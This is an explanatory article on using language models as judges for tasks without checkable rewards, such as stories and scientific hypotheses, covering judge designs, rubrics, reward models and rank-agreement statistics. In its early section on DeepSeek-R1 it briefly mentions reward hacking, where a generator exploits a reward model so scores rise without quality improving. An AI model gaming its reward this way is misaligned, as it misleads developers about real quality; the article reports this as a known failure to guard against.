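# LLM Judges for Tasks Whose Results Cannot Be Checked: Stories, Scientific Ideas and Agreement with Human Experts

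## Why some tasks have no checkable reward, and what a judge supplies

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that scores or compares pieces of work for quality. The work usually comes from another language model, here called the generator (many papers call it the policy). Developers use judges for tasks such as writing a story or proposing a scientific hypothesis because there is no test for whether an output is good. They commonly defend this choice with an agreement study, in which experts and the judge rank the same sample of outputs and the two rankings turn out to be similar.

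An expert here is someone with trained or professional knowledge of the task, such as a novelist for stories or an immunologist for a hypothesis about immune cells. Crowd workers and ordinary readers are lay raters. A judge can agree with experts but not with lay raters, or the reverse.

### Rewards that a program can check

A reward is a number that a training or search procedure assigns to an output and is designed to increase. When the task is to write a function that sorts a list, a unit test (a small program that checks another program) can run the function on a few lists and compare the results with the correct order. The test takes milliseconds and gives the same result no matter who runs it. When the task is to write a story about a lighthouse keeper, a program can count the words and confirm that a lighthouse appears, but a boring story can pass both checks.

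The unit test gives a verifiable reward, meaning a score from a check that settles whether the output is correct. A score for how engaging the story is would be an unverifiable reward, since no such check exists. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Its reward is a fixed number (10 in the paper) if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise. Half of its roughly 30,000 training prompts were mathematics problems with known answers. The other half were instructions with constraints that code could check, much like counting the words in the story.

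Verifiability comes in degrees. A sorting function might pass five unit tests and then fail on a list with repeated numbers. Bo An (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, calls this one-sided verifiability, because failing a test proves the program wrong but passing doesn't prove it right. Training that rewards every pass can therefore reward shortcuts, so An proposes learning only from the failures. A programmer who finds a gap in the tests can write another one, but nobody knows what test would let a program recognise a good story.

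### What cheap checks did for training and search

In reinforcement learning, each of the generator's outputs receives a reward, and training makes well-rewarded outputs more likely. The best-known demonstration with checkable rewards is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, described in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It was trained on mathematics, code and logic, with rewards that came only from fixed rules. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the known one. For code, a compiler ran the submission against test cases.

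The generator wrote 16 answers to each question. The algorithm then took each answer's reward, subtracted the average of the 16 rewards, and divided by their standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Each right answer then gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and training shifts the generator toward the right answers. No person has to explain what the right answers did well. During training, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

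Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, which makes more than five million graded answers. No panel of experts could mark that many, but a rule can, and it applies the same standard to the last answer as to the first, even though the generator changes a great deal during training.

Guo and colleagues kept trained reward models (judges fitted to data about which outputs people or other models prefer) out of this reasoning work because they had seen generators exploit such models in large-scale training. They later needed them to make the finished DeepSeek-R1 helpful in general conversation, but used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. They had found that more steps could lead to reward hacking, where the score keeps rising without quality improving. Guo and colleagues say that a dependable reward is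 hard to construct for tasks such as writing, and describe scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks as an open challenge. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that models optimised for open-ended writing without a verifier tend to produce fluent text of low quality.

Checks are also useful after training. Inference scaling means using more computation when the model runs, by sampling, searching or revising, without changing the model. Its simplest form is best-of-N, in which the generator produces N candidates for one prompt, a judge or other scorer rates each one, and the system returns the candidate with the highest score.

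How much this gains depends on the scorer. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a model that was modest for its time tried to fix real software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. It fixed 15.9% with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250 attempts, more than the best single-attempt system of the day, which fixed 43%. The benchmark's own unit tests picked out the successes, so the 56% applies only if whoever runs the system has tests as good as those.

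The same team then tried mathematics word problems without a checker. When a small model went from 100 to 10,000 attempts per problem, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. But the system still had to choose which attempt to submit. The two usual methods are to take the most common answer or the answer that a reward model scores highest. With the extra attempts, the better of the two methods' results rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems answered correctly.

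These word problems have definite answers, and *Tulu 3* used problems from the same collection as a source of verifiable rewards. But a task can have a verifiable reward in training and still lack one in use, because a user with a new problem does not have the answer key that the developer had when training the model.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes the chance of success as the probability that a correct candidate exists times the probability that the selector picks it if it does. More sampling raises the first probability quite predictably. The second depends on the scorer, and adding more scorers may not help much, because their mistakes overlap. In the public data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges, even though all the judges were, at least in principle, looking for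 the same thing.

### How far science can be checked

Mathematics shows what checks can and cannot settle. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. In October 2026 OpenAI released results from an unreleased model, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by and for mathematicians who use Lean, counts 722 papers in the release, around 45% of them with Lean code. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

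A person still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the theorem in the paper. The post gives an example of two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, so setting a, b and c to zero refutes the statement as written. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any attempted proof. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. In one case the paper proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, while the code covers a corollary. Someone who knows Lean can usually compare the two statements easily, but it gets harder when the definitions run to thousands of lines, as they do for the classification of finite simple groups.

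The truth of a growing part of mathematics can be checked, though some human reading is still needed. Such checks don't establish whether a true theorem is worth having. In September 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI can now solve major open problems, but they objected to treating this as the goal. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. The proxy worked well in the past because a solution to a famous problem nearly always brought new ideas. They worry that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could break that link.

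Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding. But Nguyen added that what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, has changed repeatedly and will change again. A proof checker like Lean can't help settle this argument, because both sides can accept every proof and still disagree about what the proofs are worth.

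Even truth is harder to establish outside mathematics. In their survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) require a good scientific idea to be both novel and valuable, where valuable means correct, plausible, feasible or useful. A novel idea may still be nonsense, and a valuable one may already be widely known. They also report that the field has no standard metrics for novelty or value.

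### Three reasons for having no check

"Unverifiable" covers at least three different situations.

The mildest reason a task lacks a checkable reward is that it has several good answers, so there is no answer key to compare with. Such a task can still be checked if a computer can test for what the good answers have in common. For example, thousands of different programs sort a list correctly, and all of them pass the same unit test. Checking becomes difficult when nobody can write down what the good answers have in common.

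A check may also exist but be slow or expensive. Testing whether a compound shrinks tumours in mice takes months and requires a laboratory. Slow checks can be a problem even in software engineering, where Guo and colleagues did little large-scale reinforcement learning because each attempt took too long to evaluate.

People may also disagree about the standard itself. More time and money would not help in that case, because they don't agree on what an experiment should measure.

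Stories have the first and last of these problems. Many different stories about a lighthouse keeper could be good without sharing any testable property, and readers differ over what makes one good. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), which describes a reward model for storytelling, notes that human evaluation of creative writing is expensive and that raters often disagree. Even a developer who could afford many more raters would still lack a check, because the raters would still disagree.

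Only some qualities of a hypothesis can be checked. Its truth usually can be, but the work is slow and expensive. The question of which hypothesis to pursue has several good answers, and people can disagree about importance, as in the dispute that the Fields Medallists started. An earlier paper with the same idea shows that a hypothesis is not novel, but failing to find such a paper is only weak evidence that it is.

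The reason a task has no checkable reward determines what a judge could be right about. When the check is only slow, a judge's score is a forecast that the experiment can eventually test. When people dispute the standard, a judge can at best reproduce the taste of some group, and somebody has to choose the group.

### What a judge supplies

A judge gives a score to work that would otherwise have none, quickly and cheaply enough to be used thousands of times. The simplest kind is a prompted judge, an existing language model given instructions and usually a rubric, or list of criteria. *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (Gan, Mooney and colleagues, 2025) explains that prompted judges are so common because there is usually too little data to train a robust reward model for goals such as making a chart insightful or a story engaging. Practitioners therefore ask a general-purpose model to judge the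 result.

Developers use these scores in three ways. They evaluate models, for instance by having a judge score 500 stories from each of two generators and comparing the averages. They select among outputs, as in best-of-N. They also train models by reinforcement learning, with the judge's score as the reward.

Gan and colleagues report both an agreement study and the second of these uses in one paper. Their system turns a data set into charts with written insights. They first compared candidate judges with four people experienced in data science and visualisation, and report a Kendall's τ of 0.55 for the judge they chose (τ measures how far two rankings agree, with 1 for identical order and 0 for no relation). They then used judges to guide the search for better reports, and the mean score rose from 61.64 to 65.86 out of 100. Because a judge also awarded those scores, the rise shows better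 reports only if the agreement with people also holds for the reports that the search found. Gan and colleagues warn that repeated refinement on a judge's scores can amplify early misjudgments.

The central question about LLM judges is whether agreement with experts on a sample justifies each of the three uses. There is good reason to doubt that one agreement figure could justify them all, because a judge's errors affect each use differently. If a judge's scores are right on average but randomly off by a few points on any given story, the errors largely cancel over 500 stories, and a comparison of two generators comes out about right unless the judge favors one generator's style. In best-of-N, the errors do not cancel. The story with the highest score wins, and a score can be high partly because of error, so the more candidates there are, the more error is likely to have inflated the winner's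 score.

Training changes the generator in whatever direction raises the judge's score. After enough steps, it may be writing stories unlike any that the experts ranked, so the agreement measured between the experts and the judge may not hold for the new stories.

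## How an LLM judge is built

The developer of a prompted judge first has to decide how many outputs to give the model at once. The model can grade one story, or compare two and pick the better one. Enough of these picks can be combined into a ranking.

### Grading one output

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes the simplest design. The prompt contains an instruction, a scoring scale with a description of each possible score, a question and an answer. Only the question and answer change between calls. For school essays, the judge received the 1-to-6 scale that expert graders had used and returned a number. Grading 20 essays takes 20 calls, and adding another essay later takes one more.

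Grades like these are coarse. If most competent stories get a 7 or an 8 out of 10, a best-of-N search will often end in a tie. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a tie rate of 27% when a judge gave whole-number scores to different attempts at the same command-line task.

### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric breaks the overall impression into smaller questions. In the common version, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) set it out in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, each criterion has a weight and the judge answers true or false to each one. The score is then

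r = (sum of weights of satisfied criteria) / (sum of positive weights)

Suppose a rubric for the lighthouse story gives 5 points if the keeper makes a choice that requires a sacrifice, 3 if the ending follows from that choice, and 2 if the lighthouse matters to the plot. It subtracts 4 if the last paragraph explains the moral. The score is the total divided by 10, the sum of the positive weights. A story with a sacrifice and a lighthouse that matters, but an arbitrary ending, scores (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. If it also explains its moral, it scores (5 + 2 − 4) / 10 = 0.3. Because the denominator excludes the penalty, a story that does everything right scores 1, and one that only explains its moral scores −0.4.

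With a weighted sum, a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. A story without any choice that requires a sacrifice can still get 0.5 from the other two criteria, the same as a story that has only the choice, which is the wrong result if the choice is essential. The judges in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) avoid this by passing an output only if the answer to every check is yes. Overlapping criteria are also a problem, because a rubric that includes both "vivid description" and "sensory detail" probably counts the same thing twice. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a method that made judges more accurate by splitting broad criteria into finer ones, dropping redundant ones and lowering the weights of correlated ones.

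The judge can assess all the criteria in one call or each criterion in a separate call. For four criteria and 20 stories, separate calls mean 80 calls instead of 20, but they keep an odd verdict on one criterion from affecting the others. *RPC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about research papers, reports this benefit from scoring each dimension separately.

Narrow criteria also make verdicts more repeatable. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, a judge went through 510 rubric checks five times and gave the same verdict all five times on 99.2% of them. The judge could still have made the same mistakes each time. One reason to suspect this comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), where a simple classifier that saw only the wording of a criterion, not the answer, predicted the judge's verdict better than chance. Part of this result may reflect easy criteria that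 nearly every answer meets, rather than errors by the judge.

### Comparing two outputs and ranking many

A pairwise prompt contains the task, the criteria and two outputs labelled A and B. The judge may reply with just a letter, but in Kwok and colleagues' version it analyses both outputs and scores each from 1 to 20. Comparing outputs side by side can reveal differences too small to change their grades if they were graded separately. But judges tend to favour one position, so careful developers run each pair in both orders, which takes two calls.

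Comparing every pair of N outputs takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, so 20 stories need 190 and 100 stories need 4,950, not counting repeats with the order swapped. The verdicts must then be combined into a ranking. Counting wins is enough if every story has been compared with every other, but it underrates a story that was compared only with strong ones.

The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this. It assigns each output a strength s and assumes that

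P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

Two equally strong stories each win half the time, and a story stronger by 1 wins about 73% of the time. A program then finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. The model assumes that quality can be measured on a single scale. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of strengths can reproduce all three verdicts.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve with different units but update after each comparison:

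new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

After each comparison, Elo adds K × (result − expected result) to a story's rating. The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result is 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400)), and K sets the step size. If K is 32 and a story rated 1600 is compared with one rated 1400, the higher-rated story's expected result is 0.76, so it gains about 8 points if it wins and loses about 24 if it loses. Elo is convenient when new stories keep arriving, but the final ratings depend partly on the order of the comparisons. Ratings from a Bradley–Terry fit to the full set of verdicts do not depend on that order.

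Most comparisons between weak candidates are unnecessary if the aim is only to find the best one. Kwok and colleagues therefore arrange the candidates in a random circle and compare only neighbours, so that each candidate appears once as the first option and once as the second. The few with the best results become "pivots", and every other candidate is then compared only with them. With 20 candidates and three pivots, this takes 74 comparisons instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair.

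### Reward models trained on preferences

A prompted judge depends on whatever the underlying model already learned about quality. A trained reward model learns from pairs of outputs with the preferred one marked. Developers usually start from a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that produces a single number, r. For each pair, training lowers the loss

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

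Here σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) is the Bradley–Terry probability that the chosen output wins, with the rewards as strengths. The loss is 0.69 if the two outputs get equal rewards. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen output is ahead by 2 and rises to 2.13 if it is behind by 2, so the pairs the model gets wrong change it the most.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 100 to every reward would change nothing, so a reward of 3 has no meaning on its own. If both outputs in a pair always answer the same prompt, as they usually do, the loss also never compares stories written for different prompts, such as a lighthouse story and a detective story. This doesn't matter in best-of-N, where all the candidates answer one prompt, but it makes the rewards a poor guide to whether a story is good enough to publish.

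A reward model also compresses disagreement among readers into a single number. If 60% of readers prefer story A to story B, the loss is lowest when A's reward is about 0.41 higher. The model could give the same small gap to two stories that nearly everyone finds almost equal, so a user cannot tell from the gap whether readers disagree or see little difference.

Once trained, such a model takes little compute to run because it needs only one pass per output and writes no text. The main expense is collecting the preference data. For stories, this data can come from readers' votes, as it did for the judges trained on LitBench, a collection of story pairs.

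### Judges that write an argument first

A generative judge writes an argument before its verdict, or after it in some designs, either because the prompt asks for one or because developers trained it to. The number of calls stays the same, but each one takes longer and costs more. In return, a person can read the argument and see, for example, that the judge got a story's ending wrong.

The evidence that LLM judges give better verdicts when they reason first is weaker than one might expect. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4o agreed with people about equally well with and without written reasoning when it had scoring criteria and a reference answer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten recent reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, and found that lowering the reasoning effort did not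 make them less accurate at marking answers right or wrong. These judges also had the correct answer, so they had less to reason about than they would in judging a story.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of judge on pairs of answers to general requests, including coding and science questions. Three reward models that output only a number agreed with the human preference on 47% to 50% of pairs, and three that wrote out their reasoning first agreed on 45% to 51%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers had selected pairs that tend to mislead judges, such as those where the worse answer is much longer or better formatted, and reasoning first did not prevent the judges from being misled. Because of this selection, the figures are a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary pairs.

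### Averages, token probabilities and panels

A language model can give the same story a 6 on one call and an 8 on the next. Taking the mean score over several calls reduces this variation. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* compared ways to combine five sampled scores, and the mean correlated best with human scores for every judge model tested.

Token probabilities can give much of the same benefit in one call. Before a model prints a score, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose the probabilities of a 6, 7 and 8 are 25%, 40% and 35% for one story, and 40%, 50% and 10% for another. An ordinary judge gives both stories a 7, the likeliest score. Multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results gives 7.1 for the first story and 6.7 for the second. Repeated calls can still help when the judge reasons before scoring, since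 it may reason differently in each call and end with different probabilities. Some providers hide these probabilities, but Kwok and colleagues offer a two-stage workaround.

One study measured how often a judge scored a successful attempt at a command-line task above a failed one. This accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.5% when the calculation used 20 possible scores instead of one, and from 74.7% to 77.4% with 16 evaluations instead of one. Averaging over three criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 76.4% for the best single criterion. These gains are useful but modest for up to 16 times as many calls, and they come from tasks where success can be checked.

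Averaging repeated scores from one model doesn't remove its consistent errors. If a judge overrates ornate prose, the average of a hundred calls will still be too high. A panel of different models can do better, because some of their biases may cancel. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had people rate how positive or how toxic several hundred sentences were. Averaging three judge models cut the average deviation from the human ratings by 37% for positivity and 35% for toxicity. But if every model on the panel overrates ornate prose, the panel will too. Iyengar found the same weakness when most of eight judges accepted the same wrong answers.

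### Adding material to the prompt

A judge may grade more accurately when it has a reference answer to compare the output with. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave their judges very hard exam questions together with the verified answers, and the judges marked 96.5% of responses correctly. The key used to check their marking came partly from agreement among the judges themselves, which inflates the figure. With a reference answer, the judge only has to check whether the response matches it. This helps a lot when there is one right answer, but a reference story could lead a judge to mark down good stories for being different.

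Giving the judge examples of grading restricts it less. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, gives its judge a rubric of 15 to 40 weighted checkpoints and expert assessments that show it how strict to be. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) fixes one interpretation of the rubric, requires the judge to point to evidence in the text, and maps the judge's scores onto the scale that human raters actually used. Agreement with people improved in most of the settings tested.

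Retrieval means searching a collection and adding the results to the prompt. *RubricRAG* (2026) retrieves rubrics that people wrote for similar health questions and uses them as examples for writing a new one. Retrieval brought the generated rubrics closer to those written by people, but they still fell short. A judge of scientific novelty probably needs to search earlier papers in the same way.

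### Which choices make a difference

Dev and colleagues compared five ways to set up a judge on four benchmarks with expert grades: student essays, replies to harmful requests, questions about biology techniques, and tasks in which an AI agent orders DNA. The first was the single-rubric prompt. The second split the rubric into a list of items, with one call per item, and the third split it into a weighted tree of criteria. In the fourth, a model rewrote the rubric in more detail. In the fifth, software searched for prompt wording that reduced errors on artificial examples. The table shows the average distance between the judge's grade and the expert's, as a share of the scale, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

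| Benchmark | Single rubric | Split rubric | Rewritten rubric | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 13.4% | 13.6% | 13.1% | 20.2% |
| Replies to harmful requests | 9.8% | 23.5% | 43.6% | 46.9% |
| Biology questions | 12.0% | 14.4% | 12.9% | 12.2% |
| DNA-ordering tasks | 3.8% | 8.6% | 13.3% | 18.8% |

Across all five judge models, the single rubric had or tied for the lowest error in 15 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The exceptions were mostly small models on the biology questions, which have up to 22 items to check. On those questions, checking one item at a time cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%.

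The report's headline result is that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points. That reduction mostly reflects a better model rather than better prompting, because the baselines were weaker models that also used the single-rubric design. The table compares the methods and supports a narrower conclusion, that elaborate set-ups often did worse than giving a capable model the experts' own rubric. Dev and colleagues suspect that the optimised prompts and the weighted trees fitted the artificial examples too closely. That could explain why splitting criteria helped Kwok and colleagues, who simply averaged theirs. The models in the RAND comparison also date from 2024 and 2025.

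The RAND team also had three administrative assistants grade a sample of essays. GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points lower than theirs. Three people are too few to establish much about lay raters, but an LLM judge may be more accurate than the people who would realistically do this kind of grading instead.

The range of the scale also affects how closely a judge agrees with people. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items once on each of three scales (0–5, 0–10 and 0–100). They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and drops if one rater always scores a point higher than the other. Agreement between the average student and the average model was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10.

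On open-ended questions from the benchmark MT-Bench, the 0–10 scale did better than 0–5, though with only 25 items per benchmark such reversals could be chance. The kind of task affected agreement much more than the scale did. On the 0–5 scale, agreement was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing but only 0.517 for the open-ended questions, which are closer to judging a story.

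Other work seems to favour finer scales. Vaugrante and Hagendorff got smaller errors with 0–1 and 0–100 than with 1–7 and −3 to 3, and *RPC-Bench* reports that decimal scores matched people's scores better than whole numbers, which bunched together. These findings are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, who allowed fractions on every scale, so a short scale with decimals would be consistent with all three. The choice of scale matters little if the scores only rank candidates, since a judge that always scores a point too high still puts them in the right order.

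In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tests, the choice of model had the largest effect overall, but no model was reliably best. For toxicity, GLM-5.3 ranked first of ten models in four combinations of prompt and scale, and ninth in two others. A developer who picks a judge because it ranked first in one set-up therefore risks getting worse results after changing the prompt.

### Who should write the rubric

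Experts are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly let a model write the rubric. RubricBench measures how much less accurate judges are with these rubrics than with human-written ones. It has 1,147 pairs of answers, each with a short list of yes-or-no criteria that people wrote after seeing only the request. Seven judge models agreed with the human preference on 47% to 60% of pairs when they wrote their own rubrics, and on 73% to 85% when they used the human ones. Generating more rubrics did not help. One judge reached 75% using only two criteria from each human list, more than any judge reached with its own rubrics.

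One request in the benchmark reads, in full, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The human-written rubric gives credit for pointing out that the interest rate is missing and asking for it. The model-written rubric gives credit for correct arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer based on a made-up rate of 3%. A judge can still make mistakes with a good rubric. In another case, the criteria required a real NFL quarterback. The judge noted that both answers failed this requirement, then chose the one that met more of the other criteria, treating an essential condition as just one criterion among several.

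In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) nearly closed the gap between rubrics a judge model writes for itself and human rubrics, without asking anyone to write a rubric. They showed a model pairs of answers with the preferred one marked, and asked what criterion would distinguish them. From about 36,600 such pairs they built a bank of criteria, learned a weight for each, and trained a selector that picks six for each new request. With the same judge model, accuracy on RubricBench was 82.8%, against 59.0% for self-written rubrics and 83.1% for human ones. On safety questions, human rubrics stayed well ahead, at 92.5% to 83.8%. The preference part of the training loss has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss, so the system is in effect a reward model with readable criteria. Models can evidently write good criteria when shown what people prefer. The method still relies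 on human judgment through the preference data, so a developer who wants an expert's standard would need experts' preferences.

There is less evidence of this kind for creative writing. *R2-Write* (2026), which trains models to revise their own writing, had judges apply rubrics to 50 creative pieces and 50 reports, and three experts agreed with 90.3% of the evaluations. But the experts were reviewing the judges' existing scores and reasons, and accepting a plausible assessment is easier than reaching the same one independently. *Aligning Autoresearch* reports that examples of expert writing matter when a model refines a rubric, and that the quality of the judge applying the rubric matters just as much.

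The answer may also depend on what the rubric is for. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) had three models write rubrics for 105 health questions that already had expert rubrics. They then had a model edit each answer to these questions until it met every model-written criterion, and checked the edited answers against the expert rubrics. Answers edited to meet Claude Opus 5's rubrics met 11% of the expert criteria they had previously failed. The other two models' rubrics produced no significant gain. When the edits instead made answers fail the model-written criteria, the answers no longer met 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had met before.

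A model-written rubric can therefore detect fairly well when answers get worse and still be a poor guide to improving them. The models may not be the only cause, because editing answers to satisfy the experts' rubric barely raised their scores on the model-written rubrics either. The two kinds of rubric seem to have similar requirements for a decent answer but different criteria for what would improve it.

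## How agreement with experts is measured

Agreement studies of open-ended work usually report a rank correlation, because a best-of-N search only needs the candidates in the right order.

### Rank correlation on five stories

Suppose a judge and three editors each rank five stories, with 1 as the best. Adding up the editors' ranks for each story and sorting the stories by total gives a combined expert ranking.

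| Story | Judge | Editor 1 | Editor 2 | Editor 3 | Editors combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Kendall's τ looks at every pair of stories. If two rankings of n stories put C pairs in the same order and D pairs in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Five stories make ten pairs. The judge's ranking differs from the combined ranking on two of them, A against B and D against E, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

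Spearman's ρ depends on how far each story moves between the rankings. If d is the difference between a story's two ranks, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Four of the stories differ by one place between the two rankings and C has the same place in both, so Σd² is 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The same two rankings therefore give 0.8 or 0.6 depending on the statistic, and a reader comparing studies needs to know which one each study used.

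Kendall's W measures agreement among several raters at once. For m raters,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where S is the sum of squared differences between each story's rank total and the average total. The editors' totals are 6, 5, 7, 14 and 13, the average is 9, and S is 70, so W = 0.78. W is 1 when all the rankings are identical, but unrelated rankings do not give 0. They give 1/m on average, or 0.33 for three raters. The formula (mW − 1)/(m − 1) converts W into the average Spearman's ρ between two raters, which is 0.67 for the editors. With four raters, a W of 0.6 means an average ρ of only 0.47.

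### How much a τ of 0.6 proves

A Kendall's τ of 0.6 is weak evidence of agreement when only five stories are ranked. Five stories can be ordered in 120 ways, and 14 of those orderings disagree with the judge's on two pairs or fewer, which gives a τ of 0.6 or more. A random ranking would therefore score that high about 12% of the time.

Ranking more stories quickly reduces the chance variation in τ. For two unrelated rankings of n stories without ties, the standard deviation of τ is √(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))), which is 0.41 for 5 stories, 0.16 for 20 and 0.07 for 100. Averaging τ over many small rankings also reduces this variation. If the judge and the editors rank five stories for each of ten prompts, the average τ has a standard deviation of 0.13 by chance alone, so an average of 0.6 would be strong evidence of some relation.

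Even when a judge's scores are known to correlate with those of experts, the strength of the correlation can be uncertain. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), a study of how to evaluate summaries, calculated confidence intervals for the correlation between automatic metrics and human scores, and found that they were wide but narrowed as the sample grew. Two judges with τ values of 0.50 and 0.60 may well be equally good.

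If there are no ties, τ also converts directly into pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that the judge orders as the experts do:

pairwise accuracy = (1 + τ)/2

The judge in the example gets 80% of pairs right. A τ of 0.55, which Gan and colleagues report for their chart judge, corresponds to an accuracy of 77.5%. Guessing gives a τ of 0 and an accuracy of 50%.

### Easy pairs and tied scores

A judge's accuracy depends on which pairs it is tested on. A judge that is right 95% of the time when one story is much better than the other, and 60% of the time when they are close in quality, would score 77.5% on a sample with equal numbers of both kinds of pair. In a best-of-N search among drafts from one good generator, most of the top drafts are close, so the same judge would be right about 60% of the time, which is a τ of about 0.2.

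Agreement figures from two studies are comparable only if their pairs are equally hard to judge, and researchers often choose pairs in ways that affect the difficulty. Gan and colleagues chose reports at evenly spaced points between a judge's lowest and highest scores, which produces easier pairs than random sampling would. RubricBench instead collected pairs that tend to mislead judges.

When a judge gives ties, its measured agreement also depends on how the study counts them. Suppose the judge grades the five stories instead of ranking them, and gives A and B an 8, C a 7, and D and E a 6. It now ties the two pairs it previously got wrong and orders the other eight correctly. Dividing by all ten pairs gives a τ of 0.8. A common variant, τ-b, shrinks the denominator to allow for ties and gives 8/√(8 × 10) = 0.89. Pairwise accuracy is 100% if the study leaves out tied pairs, 90% if it counts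 a tie as half right, and 80% if it counts a tie as wrong.

All of these conventions are defensible. Half credit for a tie matches a search that breaks ties at random, so it is probably the best choice when the judge will select outputs. But if a study doesn't state its convention, readers can't tell whether its judge is perfect or no better than before.

### Exact scores and yes-or-no verdicts

A magazine that publishes every story scoring above 7 needs the judge's actual scores to match the editors'. The intraclass correlation that Li and colleagues used measures this match, which τ and ρ do not.

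For verdicts such as "publish" or "reject", the standard figure is Cohen's κ:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose an editor and an LLM judge each accept 10 of 100 stories, and only 3 of those are the same. They agree on 86 stories, the 3 they both accept and the 83 they both reject. Two people who each accepted 10% at random would be expected to agree on 82%, because both would reject most stories. Cohen's κ corrects for this chance agreement and comes to (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.22, which is a better guide than the 86% for an editor who wants to find the good stories.

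The right way to calculate agreement also depends on how the judge's scores will be used. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes evalstats, a software package that chooses the correlation to match the planned test. To estimate the average quality of one generator, the package correlates the judge's raw scores with people's. To compare two generators on the same prompts, it takes the difference between the generators' scores on each prompt and correlates the judge's differences with people's. These two correlations can be very different. If some prompts are hard and every story written for them is poor, the judge and the people will both give those stories low scores, and the raw correlation will be high even if the judge cannot tell which generator wrote the better story.

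### Ranking models and ranking single outputs

Generators are much easier to compare than single stories because random errors largely cancel when scores are averaged over many stories. Suppose the quality of each generator's stories varies with a standard deviation of 1, the judge's errors have the same standard deviation, and generator X's stories are better than generator Y's by 0.3 on average. If the judge scores one story from each, X's story gets the higher score only 56% of the time, but with 500 stories from each, X's average score is higher more than 99.9% of the time.

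A high correlation across models is therefore weak evidence that the judge can pick the best of 20 drafts. Comparisons between models can also be wrong. For example, if the judge adds 0.5 to everything written in model Y's style, a test on 500 stories will almost certainly put Y ahead, even if the models write equally well.

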